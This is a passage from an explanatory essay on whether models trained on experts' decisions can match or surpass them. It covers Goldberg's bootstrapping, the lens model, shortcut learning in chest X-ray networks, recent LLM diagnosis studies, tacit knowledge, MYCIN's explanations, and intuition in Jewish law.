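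Someone must also check that the intended readers understand the interpretable model, which counting its rules can't establish. A patient who has never heard of creatinine won't understand a list of three conditions that mentions it. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each column in two datasets. The researchers then chose the ten most useful columns and, from those, kept the five that the raters understood best. They report that accuracy remained high, but they have not yet tested the resulting explanations on users.

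An interpretable model that matches the best opaque model shows that there is no trade-off on that task, but one that does worse does not prove there is a trade-off, because a better interpretable model may still exist. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, based on CART, a 1984 program that chooses branches one at a time without checking whether a better whole tree exists. Rudin replies that Breiman mistook CART's grade for a grade on trees in general. Current programs can search directly for the most accurate small tree, often within minutes.

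## Can a model trained on experts' decisions equal or surpass them?

A model can surpass the experts it learns from, even when it is trained only on their decisions, mistakes included. In the 1960s, psychologists fitted simple formulas to individual experts' past judgements and then used the formulas in place of the experts. The formulas were often a little more accurate than the people they copied. This method is called judgemental bootstrapping, and it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also known as bootstrapping.

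### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this on the diagnosis of psychiatric patients. The 861 patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, had filled in the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire scored on 11 scales. Slightly under half had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient from these scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

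For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings:

predicted rating = constant + w₁ × (scale 1) + w₂ × (scale 2) + … + w₁₁ × (scale 11)

Goldberg used the patients' diagnoses only after the weights were chosen, to test whether the psychologists or their formulas came closer to the diagnoses. The table gives correlations with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

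| Source of the rating | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate copy | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula copying that average | 0.33 |
| Best weights, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

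A weighted sum of MMPI scores did better than the psychologists, who believed that a profile has to be read as a pattern in which the meaning of one score depends on the others. A weighted sum cannot represent such patterns. But the improvement was small, and even the best weights predicted the diagnosis only moderately well. The reference standard was itself another clinical diagnosis, which is weaker than a biopsy.

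### What the copy leaves out

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired, bored or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores.

The size of the benefit follows from a short derivation. Split each of the judge's ratings into two parts:

rating = formula's prediction + remainder

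The judge's linear predictability, written R_s, is the correlation between the ratings and the formula's predictions. Because of the way the weights are fitted, it equals the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions divided by the spread of the ratings. Now suppose that the remainder is pure inconsistency and has no relationship to the truth. The ratings and the predictions then have the same covariance with the truth, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two spreads:

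judge's correlation = covariance / (spread of ratings × spread of truth)

formula's correlation = covariance / (spread of predictions × spread of truth)

The two differ only in one spread, so:

formula's correlation = judge's correlation / R_s

If a judge's ratings correlate 0.30 with the truth and R_s is 0.80, the formula's predictions will correlate 0.375 with the truth. The formula does better because it applies the judge's own knowledge more consistently than the judge does.

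Goldberg's typical psychologist had a correlation of 0.28 and an R_s of 0.77, which would give the formula 0.36. It reached only 0.31. Some of what the formula threw away must therefore have been useful. The lens model equation allows for this. It takes its name from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a person who sees the truth only through a set of cues, as if through a lens:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

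| Symbol | Meaning | Goldberg's typical psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | The judge's correlation with the truth | 0.28 |
| G | How closely a formula fitted to the judge agrees with one fitted to the truth | 0.68 |
| R_e | How well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth | 0.46 |
| R_s | How well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the judge | 0.77 |
| C | The correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

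The formula that replaces the judge has a correlation of G × R_e with the truth. Subtracting the judge's own correlation gives the gain:

gain = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

With these figures, consistency adds 0.072 and the lost insight costs 0.046. The difference is 0.026, close to the 0.028 that Goldberg measured.

The gain disappears if R_s is 1, because the judge then already behaves exactly like the formula. It also disappears if the judge's unmodelled insight adds as much accuracy as the formula's greater consistency would. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, that would have happened if C had been about 0.13 instead of 0.08. The average of all 29 psychologists' judgements did have a C of 0.13, and it was more consistent than the typical individual because random lapses tend to cancel out in an average. A model of that average predicted slightly less accurately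 than the average itself.

C can reflect two kinds of insight. A dermatologist might worry about an uneven colour only when the mole has also grown, a pattern that a weighted sum would miss but a neural network could learn from enough cases. The dermatologist might also have noticed something that nobody recorded, such as how the patient described the mole, which no model could learn to use because it is missing from the input.

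### Later tests of bootstrapping

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. On average, people's judgements correlated 0.55 with the truth, and formulas built to copy those judgements correlated an estimated 0.64. The formulas' advantage was smaller when the judges were experienced and when they had to find or assess the cues themselves, as a doctor examining a patient does. Many of the tasks were laboratory exercises, some with only two or three cues.

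*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) examined 52 tasks that resembled real decisions, excluding those in which judges received feedback. The models did better than the judges they copied in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for experts included zero.

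The average gain was zero in the 14 medical tasks. Models trained on nine nuclear medicine physicians' estimates of the chance of coronary artery disease gained 0.07, measured against an X-ray examination of the arteries. Models trained on three pathologists' judgements of the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides lost 0.01, measured against how long the patients lived.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also recalculated the results to correct for measurement error and similar problems, using the studies that reported enough information. The estimated gain in medicine then rose to 0.35, so the answer depends a lot on the correction. A hospital should not expect an improvement of that size, because the corrected figure estimates what better measurements would have shown. The uncorrected results support the weaker conclusion that a simple model of a medical expert's judgements is usually about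 as good as the expert.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, isolated the effect of consistency by removing the expert's knowledge of how to weight the evidence. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated the candidates on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel tested how well that overall rating predicted supervisors' later assessments of job performance.

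Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum, using seven positive weights chosen at random. They applied the same weights to every candidate and repeated this 10,000 times, with new weights each time. For comparison, they also drew separate random weights for each candidate.

| Way of combining the seven ratings | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
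| Psychologists' overall judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The consistent random weights beat the psychologists in 77 per cent of runs at Company A and in every run for the other two samples. At Company B, the psychologists' overall judgement was hardly better than weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next. Robyn Dawes's earlier paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, made a similar case for simple formulas and discussed using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

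Yu and Kuncel's experts may have had information that the formula lacked, including interviews and CVs. This information can sometimes help an expert see that a case is exceptional, but Yu and Kuncel argue that real exceptions are rare and that people see exceptions too often. They add that experts can have a poor understanding of how they weight evidence.

The formulas still depended on the psychologists for the hardest part of the work, which was producing the seven ratings that the random weights combined. The study shows that experts are bad at adding up evidence, but it does not show whether they are bad at noticing it. Neural networks that start from a photograph have to notice the evidence as well as add it up.

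A more recent experiment used ordinary people instead of experts. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans to estimate average monthly high temperatures in cities around the world, then trained models on the estimates. Neither the participants nor the models received the true temperatures. Replacing the participants' estimates with the models' predictions improved accuracy, especially for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where the task was hardest.

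Bootstrapping can therefore be used where there are no outcomes to learn from, which is why Goldberg originally proposed it. A program could remove a posek's lapses of attention in the same way, but whether this would improve the rulings depends on what accuracy means for a religious ruling.

### Learning from many experts at once

Pooling the judgements of several experts usually helps more than copying one of them. In Goldberg's data, the averaged judgements of the 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for a typical model of a single psychologist.

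Suppose three doctors are each right about 80 per cent of cases and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, and with five such doctors the figure would be 94.2 per cent. The drawback is that every doctor has to look at every case.

A model can get much of this benefit even when only one doctor has judged each case. For example, the training data might include 100 very similar photographs of melanoma, each labelled by one dermatologist, with 80 labelled "melanoma" and 20 wrongly labelled "benign". If the model cannot distinguish the wrongly labelled photographs from the others, its loss is lowest when it gives melanoma a probability of 0.80 for every photograph. Its most likely answer is then always the majority label, "melanoma", so it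 is right about all 100, while the dermatologists were right about 80.

This requires enough similar cases, because a large network that trains for too long on too few photographs can memorise the wrong labels one by one. It also requires the correct answer to be the most common one, which it isn't for some kinds of case.

### Mistakes that a model copies

Training a model on experts' verdicts removes their scattered errors, but the model repeats their common ones every time. Suppose dermatologists label 100 photographs of a pale, unusual melanoma that most of them mistake for something harmless, marking 60 "benign" and 40 "melanoma". The model will learn to answer "benign" for all 100, missing even the 40 cancers the dermatologists caught.

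Goldberg knew of this problem and quoted Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if the judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. Pooling judgements has the same weakness. If the three doctors who are each right 80 per cent of the time all make the same mistake in 10 per cent of cases, and err independently in the rest, their majority is right about 87 per cent of the time instead of 89.6. Adding more doctors who share the mistake could not raise that figure above 90.

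One response is to train the model on only some of the experts' decisions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga and Jeanselme, 2021) proposes a method that estimates where experts would agree, even if only one expert assessed each case. The model learns from the experts' decisions in those cases and from recorded outcomes in the rest. This avoids a good deal of noise and uses considerations that the recorded outcomes leave out. But experts can agree and be wrong, as surgeons were about radical mastectomy, so the method would need an independent check on the cases where agreement is strongest.

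Another response is to get better labels for a small part of the data. Krause and colleagues trained their retinal model mostly on grades from ordinary graders, who often disagreed. They then tuned it using a much smaller set of images that retinal specialists had discussed until they agreed on a grade. The model's AUC for detecting moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy rose from 0.934 to 0.986. The researchers also gave the model sharper images, so the better labels account for only part of the improvement.

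Measured against the specialists' agreed grades, three general ophthalmologists deciding by majority detected 83.8 per cent of cases of moderate or worse disease and correctly cleared 98.1 per cent of the other images. The model detected 97.1 per cent and cleared 92.3 per cent. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the ophthalmologists would miss about 16 cases and the model 3, but the model would send 69 healthy people for further tests instead of 17. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Changing the model's threshold can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other.

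### When a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also reproduce experts' verdicts by using evidence that no expert would accept, which researchers call shortcut learning. The model that permits a stew because the question contains the word "drop" is an invented example, but there is a real one involving chest X-rays.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays whose labels came from radiologists' reports. In one experiment they combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1 per cent did. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University, which were not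 part of its training data.

Because pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, the network could score well by recognising where an X-ray came from. Other networks in the study could do this almost perfectly. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other site, would have produced an AUC of 0.861. Rudin's example of an X-ray network that learned to use the word "portable" as a clue comes from this research.

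The radiologists' labels may have been perfectly good, but the problem was that other features of the training data happened to correlate with them. A radiologist who moved to Indiana would still have looked at the lungs instead of relying on those features. Collecting more labels from the same two hospitals would not have corrected the model's error.

### Language models that outscore doctors

The most prominent medical results of 2026 come from language models. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two senior physicians each received the written record as it stood at three points and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and could rarely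 guess. The table shows how often the lists included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, these percentages correspond to 51 of the 76 patients for the model, and 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The gap was widest at this stage, when the records held the least information. The sample was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's triage score runs from roughly 57 to 78 per cent, and two physicians are too few to represent the profession. The scorers gave the same mark only 54 per cent of the time. Still, the patients were real and chosen at random, and nobody had tidied up their records for the test.

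Brodeur and colleagues note that the comparison covered only text, while doctors can also see and hear the patient. Emergency staff also often have to decide where to send a patient and what to do immediately, before anyone knows the diagnosis. In a separate set of teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Newer models had already replaced o1 by the time the paper appeared.

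In October 2026, Science published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system starts with a brief description of a patient and has to ask questions and order tests to learn more. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while general physicians got 36.1 per cent of the same cases right. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent. The tests the system chose would have cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians chose.

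Much of this performance came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt scored 78.9 per cent on the journal cases. The panel added about four points and saved around 3,000 dollars per case, but made no significant difference in the emergency cases. The physicians were also a weaker comparison than normal hospital care, because they worked alone, while specialists or whole teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The study shows a very large advantage over individual generalists in a simulation. Microsoft plans to test the system alongside normal care in Boston.

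Neither system learned from decisions alone, because language models also train on textbooks and case reports in which doctors explain their diagnoses. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the Boston research, also notes that OpenAI built o1 to write a chain of thought before it answers. The results show that AI can match or beat experienced physicians at diagnosing from written information, but not whether a model could do so after training only on pairs of cases and decisions.

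### Heart scans and the direct test

Medical imaging offers a more direct test, because many imaging networks still learn mainly from specialists' readings. *Complete AI-Enabled Echocardiography Interpretation With Multitask Deep Learning* (Holste, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, PanEcho, which interprets echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). The researchers trained it on 1.2 million videos from 32,265 examinations at hospitals and clinics in the Yale New Haven system. The labels were the findings and measurements that cardiologists had reported during routine care, without their reasons.

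PanEcho performs 39 tasks, including detecting narrowed valves and estimating the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Unlike the pneumonia network, it was about as accurate on scans from elsewhere as on scans from Yale. Its estimates of the ejection fraction differed from the cardiologists' by an average of 4.2 percentage points at Yale and 4.5 points elsewhere. For detecting severe narrowing of the aortic valve, its AUC was 0.98 at Yale and 1.00 elsewhere.

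The study used the cardiologist's report on each scan as the reference standard, so it shows that a network can agree closely with cardiologists across most of an examination, but cannot show that it is more accurate than they are.

An earlier trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), more directly compared people with a network trained on clinicians' measurements of previous scans. For each of 3,495 scans, either the network or a sonographer (the technician who records and measures such scans), chosen at random, made the first estimate of the ejection fraction. A cardiologist then reviewed the estimate without knowing its source. The cardiologists substantially changed 16.8 per cent of the network's estimates and 27.2 per cent of the sonographers'.

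The final figures could also be checked against an independent reading, because another cardiologist had already read every scan during ordinary care. The final figure differed from that earlier reading by an average of 6.3 percentage points when the network made the first estimate, and 7.2 points when a sonographer did. A network trained on people's measurements therefore made better first estimates than trained staff did, as judged by the specialists responsible for the result. The trial did not compare the network with the cardiologists themselves. The gap of six or seven points between two readings of the same scan also shows how much inconsistency a model trained on experts' readings could still remove.

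## Did the experts know their own reasons?

Experts can often name the evidence that matters, but they are much less reliable about how much each piece affects their decisions. Psychologists and computer scientists have found this in research since the 1960s, mostly by comparing what people say about their judgements with the judgements themselves. People who complain that training on verdicts loses the experts' reasons are assuming that the experts could have supplied them.

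### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and cannot follow the radiologist's remarks. After several weeks of listening and looking at new pictures, the student begins to see the lungs, and later the scars and signs of disease. A neural network trained on verdicts also learns from many examples, but it never gets the radiologist's commentary.

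The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often confidently give the wrong reasons for what they do. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from left to right, from 12 to 17, 31 and 40 per cent. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

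Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually cannot observe what causes their choices and instead infer a cause from general beliefs about why people make choices. In several of the experiments, outsiders who only read a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants reported. If experts do this too, a dermatologist's stated reason for a diagnosis may come from the textbook rather than from memory of how they decided.

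The stockings are an extreme case, because the shoppers had no real difference to detect. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people's reports are more accurate when they describe what they are thinking about as they work than when they explain themselves afterwards.

### Copying a judge's decisions without copying the thinking

The formulas used in judgemental bootstrapping predict an expert's decisions well, but they do not reveal the expert's true reasons. Hoffman (1960) explained why in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, taking the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula can match all of an expert's ratings without describing the mental process behind them.

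Suppose a judge rates people from two positive scores, X and Y, and both of these formulas fit the ratings perfectly:

rating = X + Y

rating = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

If X is 3 and Y is 4, both give 7. They agree for every pair of positive scores, so no number of ratings could show which calculation the judge performs, if either.

Hoffman also wanted to compare a formula with the judge's own account. He asked judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information, or cues, according to how much each had mattered. He then calculated each cue's share in the formula:

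relative weight = (cue's weight in the formula × cue's correlation with the ratings) / R²

Here R is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the judge's ratings. The relative weights add up to 1, so they can be compared with the judge's 100 points.

Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. The formula's predictions correlated 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's. The more predictable judge had less insight, as that judge's points clearly differed from the relative weights on three cues. The other judge's points were close to the relative weights on all nine.

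Hoffman's most detailed example is a counselling psychologist, "D", who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D described a complicated method in which some scores mattered only in pairs and others only at the extremes. A formula built to follow this description correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, but a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. D had also exaggerated the importance of the pairs. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted he was generalising from one person.

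### What doctors say and what their decisions imply

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, made the same comparison with 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read 13 facts about each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol on a computer, and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Evans and colleagues varied the facts almost independently, which made it easier to separate their effects.

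Immediately afterwards, the doctors said which way each fact had influenced them and rated its importance from 0 to 10. The table compares their answers with the weights that best reproduced their decisions. Thirty-four doctors gave usable interviews and 33 gave usable decisions.

| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it favoured prescribing | Doctors whose decisions clearly showed this | Median stated importance | Average weight in decisions |
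|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |

The doctors rated family history almost as important as cholesterol, but it had about a sixth as much weight in their decisions. They often said they had used a fact when they hadn't, but they were usually right when they said they had ignored one. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew which risks were medically relevant but found it too difficult to weigh them all at once. They also cite earlier studies of rheumatologists that found similarly poor insight.

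The middle column makes the doctors look somewhat worse than they were. If the 13 facts together explained half of the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight would have needed to exceed about 0.13 to count as clear evidence, so some doctors may have given family history a small weight that the study could not detect. Hoffman's warning also applies, because a doctor could have considered family history for every patient and usually decided that it made no difference.

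Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, followed Ericsson and Simon's advice and asked 20 family doctors to think aloud as information about six patients appeared bit by bit. The doctors' remarks were consistent with looking for arguments for and against prescribing. This suggests that doctors use reasons while deciding, rather than only inventing them afterwards. But mentioning a fact doesn't show how much it influenced the decision, which is what the Plymouth doctors misjudged.

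### A one-minute lesson in sexing chicks

Philosophers and psychologists often use chick sexing as an example of a skill that nobody can explain. Hatcheries need to separate newly hatched male and female chicks, which look almost identical. Professionals sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats one sexer's remark from that paper: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

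Biederman and Shiffrar found in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987) that much of the skill could be explained. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in photographs of chicks' genitals. They then noticed that a tiny bump in this area bulged outwards in males and was flat or curved inwards in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Biederman had looked at the same photographs from time to time for almost two decades without seeing the difference.

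The researchers then asked students and academics with no experience to sort 18 photographs, without telling them which answers were right. Before trying again, half of them spent about a minute reading a page of instructions on where to look. They also read that males tend to be round like a ball, while females are flat or pointed. Five professionals also sorted the photographs.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
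|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | |

The instructions also led novices to make the same mistakes as professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 before the novices read the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. This is stronger evidence that the professionals were relying on the shape of the bump than a similar total score would be, although Hoffman's point about matching decisions still holds.

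The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. Professionals handle live chicks, which the instructions did not teach, and can press the bump to see its shape better. All five professionals got one photograph wrong, in which a female's bump looked as if it bulged outwards. The photographs also mostly showed rare and difficult types. If they had shown each type as often as it occurs in real flocks, the expected scores would have been 90 per cent for the instructed novices and 84 per cent for the professionals.

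The professionals said they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and several years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4 per cent. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types one by one. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that experts recognise these by comparing them with remembered examples, so a short rule may work for most chicks without capturing the whole skill.

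The study is good evidence that an explanation may exist even when experts cannot give one. Some of the chick sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, and it was outsiders who turned the skill into a lesson.

Outsiders can also study experts without interviewing them. *Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025) analysed about 350,000 log entries by people who tune a particle accelerator, using methods for explaining AI. The operators adjust 27 settings, and the researchers looked at which ones they mentioned together. Novices and experts sorted the settings into almost the same three groups, but experts linked the settings within each group more closely. The method shows patterns in what the operators did, but not why they did it. A posek's or doctor's past decisions could be studied in the same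 way.

### MYCIN and the missing medicine

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections, shows that rules supplied by experts can still leave things out. When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was applying. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this feature grew out of a command for finding programming errors. The team realised that the rules, translated into English, would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

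In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient had weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY several times and learned that MYCIN was checking whether the patient was taking steroids. If the patient was taking them and had bacterial meningitis, the cause might be *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria. The explanation was faithful because MYCIN was applying those rules. But MYCIN could not explain that steroids weaken the immune system, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body, such as *E. coli*, to cause an infection.

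William Clancey discovered how much was missing when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, set out the reasoning behind it:

tetracycline given to a child → drug builds up in growing bones → discoloured teeth → undesirable change to the body → do not prescribe

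MYCIN had only the first and last steps of this chain. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule that recommended two antibiotics together but did not include the fact that each makes the other more effective.

When Clancey asked the doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. The reasons existed in medical science, but the doctors were not using them to decide. Clancey thinks experienced doctors stop going through the intermediate steps of the reasoning because these are the same for every patient.

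A reason can also be useful without being true. Students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember the sign. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It considered possible types of meningitis in the order the programmers had happened to enter the rules.

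Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey was more sceptical about the justifications. He had once treated them as objective records of why a rule was correct, but now thought that people could offer any number of rationalisations for or against a rule, depending on how they used the rule. He also argued that a program is a "glass box" only for people who share the practices it was designed for.

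### Experts' rules against rules learned from examples

If experts leave things out when they state their rules, a program might do better by learning from their verdicts. *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared the two methods on soybean diseases. One set of rules came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses, and a program derived the other from a few hundred of their diagnoses. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) reports these results for 340 cases.

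| Result | Rules stated by experts | Rules learned from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |

The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease, but often failed to put it first. One of the report's worked examples suggests why. Each rule gave a score of up to 1, with 0.8 for the important signs and 0.2 for the confirming ones. A plant with mildew on the upper side of its leaves had all the important signs of powdery mildew and half of the confirming ones, so it scored:

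0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

It also had six of the seven important signs of downy mildew and half of the confirming ones, for a score of 0.79. With scores this close, slightly wrong weights could easily reverse the order. The researchers had assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so some of the errors may have come from their scoring system rather than from what the pathologists told them.

Some individual rules are also in doubt. Marion Edwards examined a public version of the data in a 1991 note, reproduced in Bloedorn's *Soybean data explanation* (1992). The experts' rule for one root disease required less rain than normal, but all ten plants with the disease had grown in wetter conditions than normal. The experts' rule and the learned rule for a leaf disease contradicted each other about rainfall, and Edwards could not tell whether the experts or the data were wrong. The public data differed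 from the data used in 1980, so these problems may not have affected the original contest.

The learned rules had an advantage because they were derived from pathologists' diagnoses and then tested on how well they predicted such diagnoses. The contest still supports the idea that experts' decisions can contain more usable knowledge than their descriptions of how they decide. It does not support opaque models, though, because people could read the rules the program learned.

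### Intuition before rules in Jewish law

Moshe Koppel, who directs the Dicta laboratory, argues in *Meta-Halakhah* (1997) that intuition comes before explicit rules in Jewish law too. People who live by the law develop a sense of what it permits, and scholars later formulate rules that capture this sense as well as they can. The host of 18Forty's *Moshe Koppel* says the book is about whether building the legal system resembles programming a computer. Koppel has also compared halakha to a language, which people speak correctly long before anyone writes down its grammar.

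If Koppel is right, a posek may sense that the stew is permitted before finding the argument that appears in the responsum. A model trained on the verdicts would then be learning from that intuition. But a written argument lets other scholars check the ruling, and lets people who lack the posek's intuition apply the same reasoning to new cases. Koppel's theory is about how the law develops over generations, so it doesn't establish how well individual poskim understand their own decisions. Researchers could test that by repeating the Plymouth experiment with invented kitchen questions that varied the amount of milk, the cost of throwing the food away and whether the spill was an accident.

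In January 2023 a reader named Asaf suggested to Michael Abraham that intuition works like machine learning. On this view, a person learns a pattern from many observations over a lifetime but cannot trace a particular answer back to a particular observation. In *Learning from Experience*, Abraham objected that a machine has no consciousness or thought, so it merely operates and doesn't learn. He was asking about the thinking behind people's conclusions.

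Asaf replied that he meant the comparison only as inspiration. Abraham then agreed that intuition comes partly from experience, but denied that it could come only from experience. When a program fits a straight line to data, for instance, a programmer has already specified a straight line and how to measure the errors, so the program doesn't learn those assumptions from the data. Another reader asked which part of human intuition doesn't come from experience. Abraham had no general test, but mentioned Hume's point that people don't learn the principle of causality from experience.

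Abraham is right that every learning program starts with assumptions, but this makes people and machines look more alike, since on his account both combine assumptions with experience. His stronger objection is that machines have no thoughts. This objection doesn't help anyone who wants reasons for a judgement, because Abraham never claims that people can explain their intuitions. It is also hard to reconcile with his later view that the method doesn't matter if a machine reaches the right result.

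### One standard for people and machines?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often expect more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. The evidence on how well people know their own reasons partly supports this view. A hospital that accepts a doctor's account of a decision without question cannot consistently reject a model for failing to give a faithful account of its own. Whether language models explain themselves any better than doctors do is a separate question.

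It is also easier to discover what influences a model. Researchers can give it thousands of invented patients, change one fact at a time and repeat the test whenever they like. The Plymouth doctors each judged 130 patients, and judging 100,000 would have been impractical.

But people can respond to questions in ways that a model trained only on verdicts cannot. If a colleague asks whether a patient's family history should change the prescription, the doctor may misremember how much it counted the first time, but will still consider it now and may change the decision. People can also learn from a sentence or a diagram, as the novice chick sexers did in a minute. Developers can correct a model that learns only from verdicts by retraining it on new examples, but not by explaining its mistake to it.

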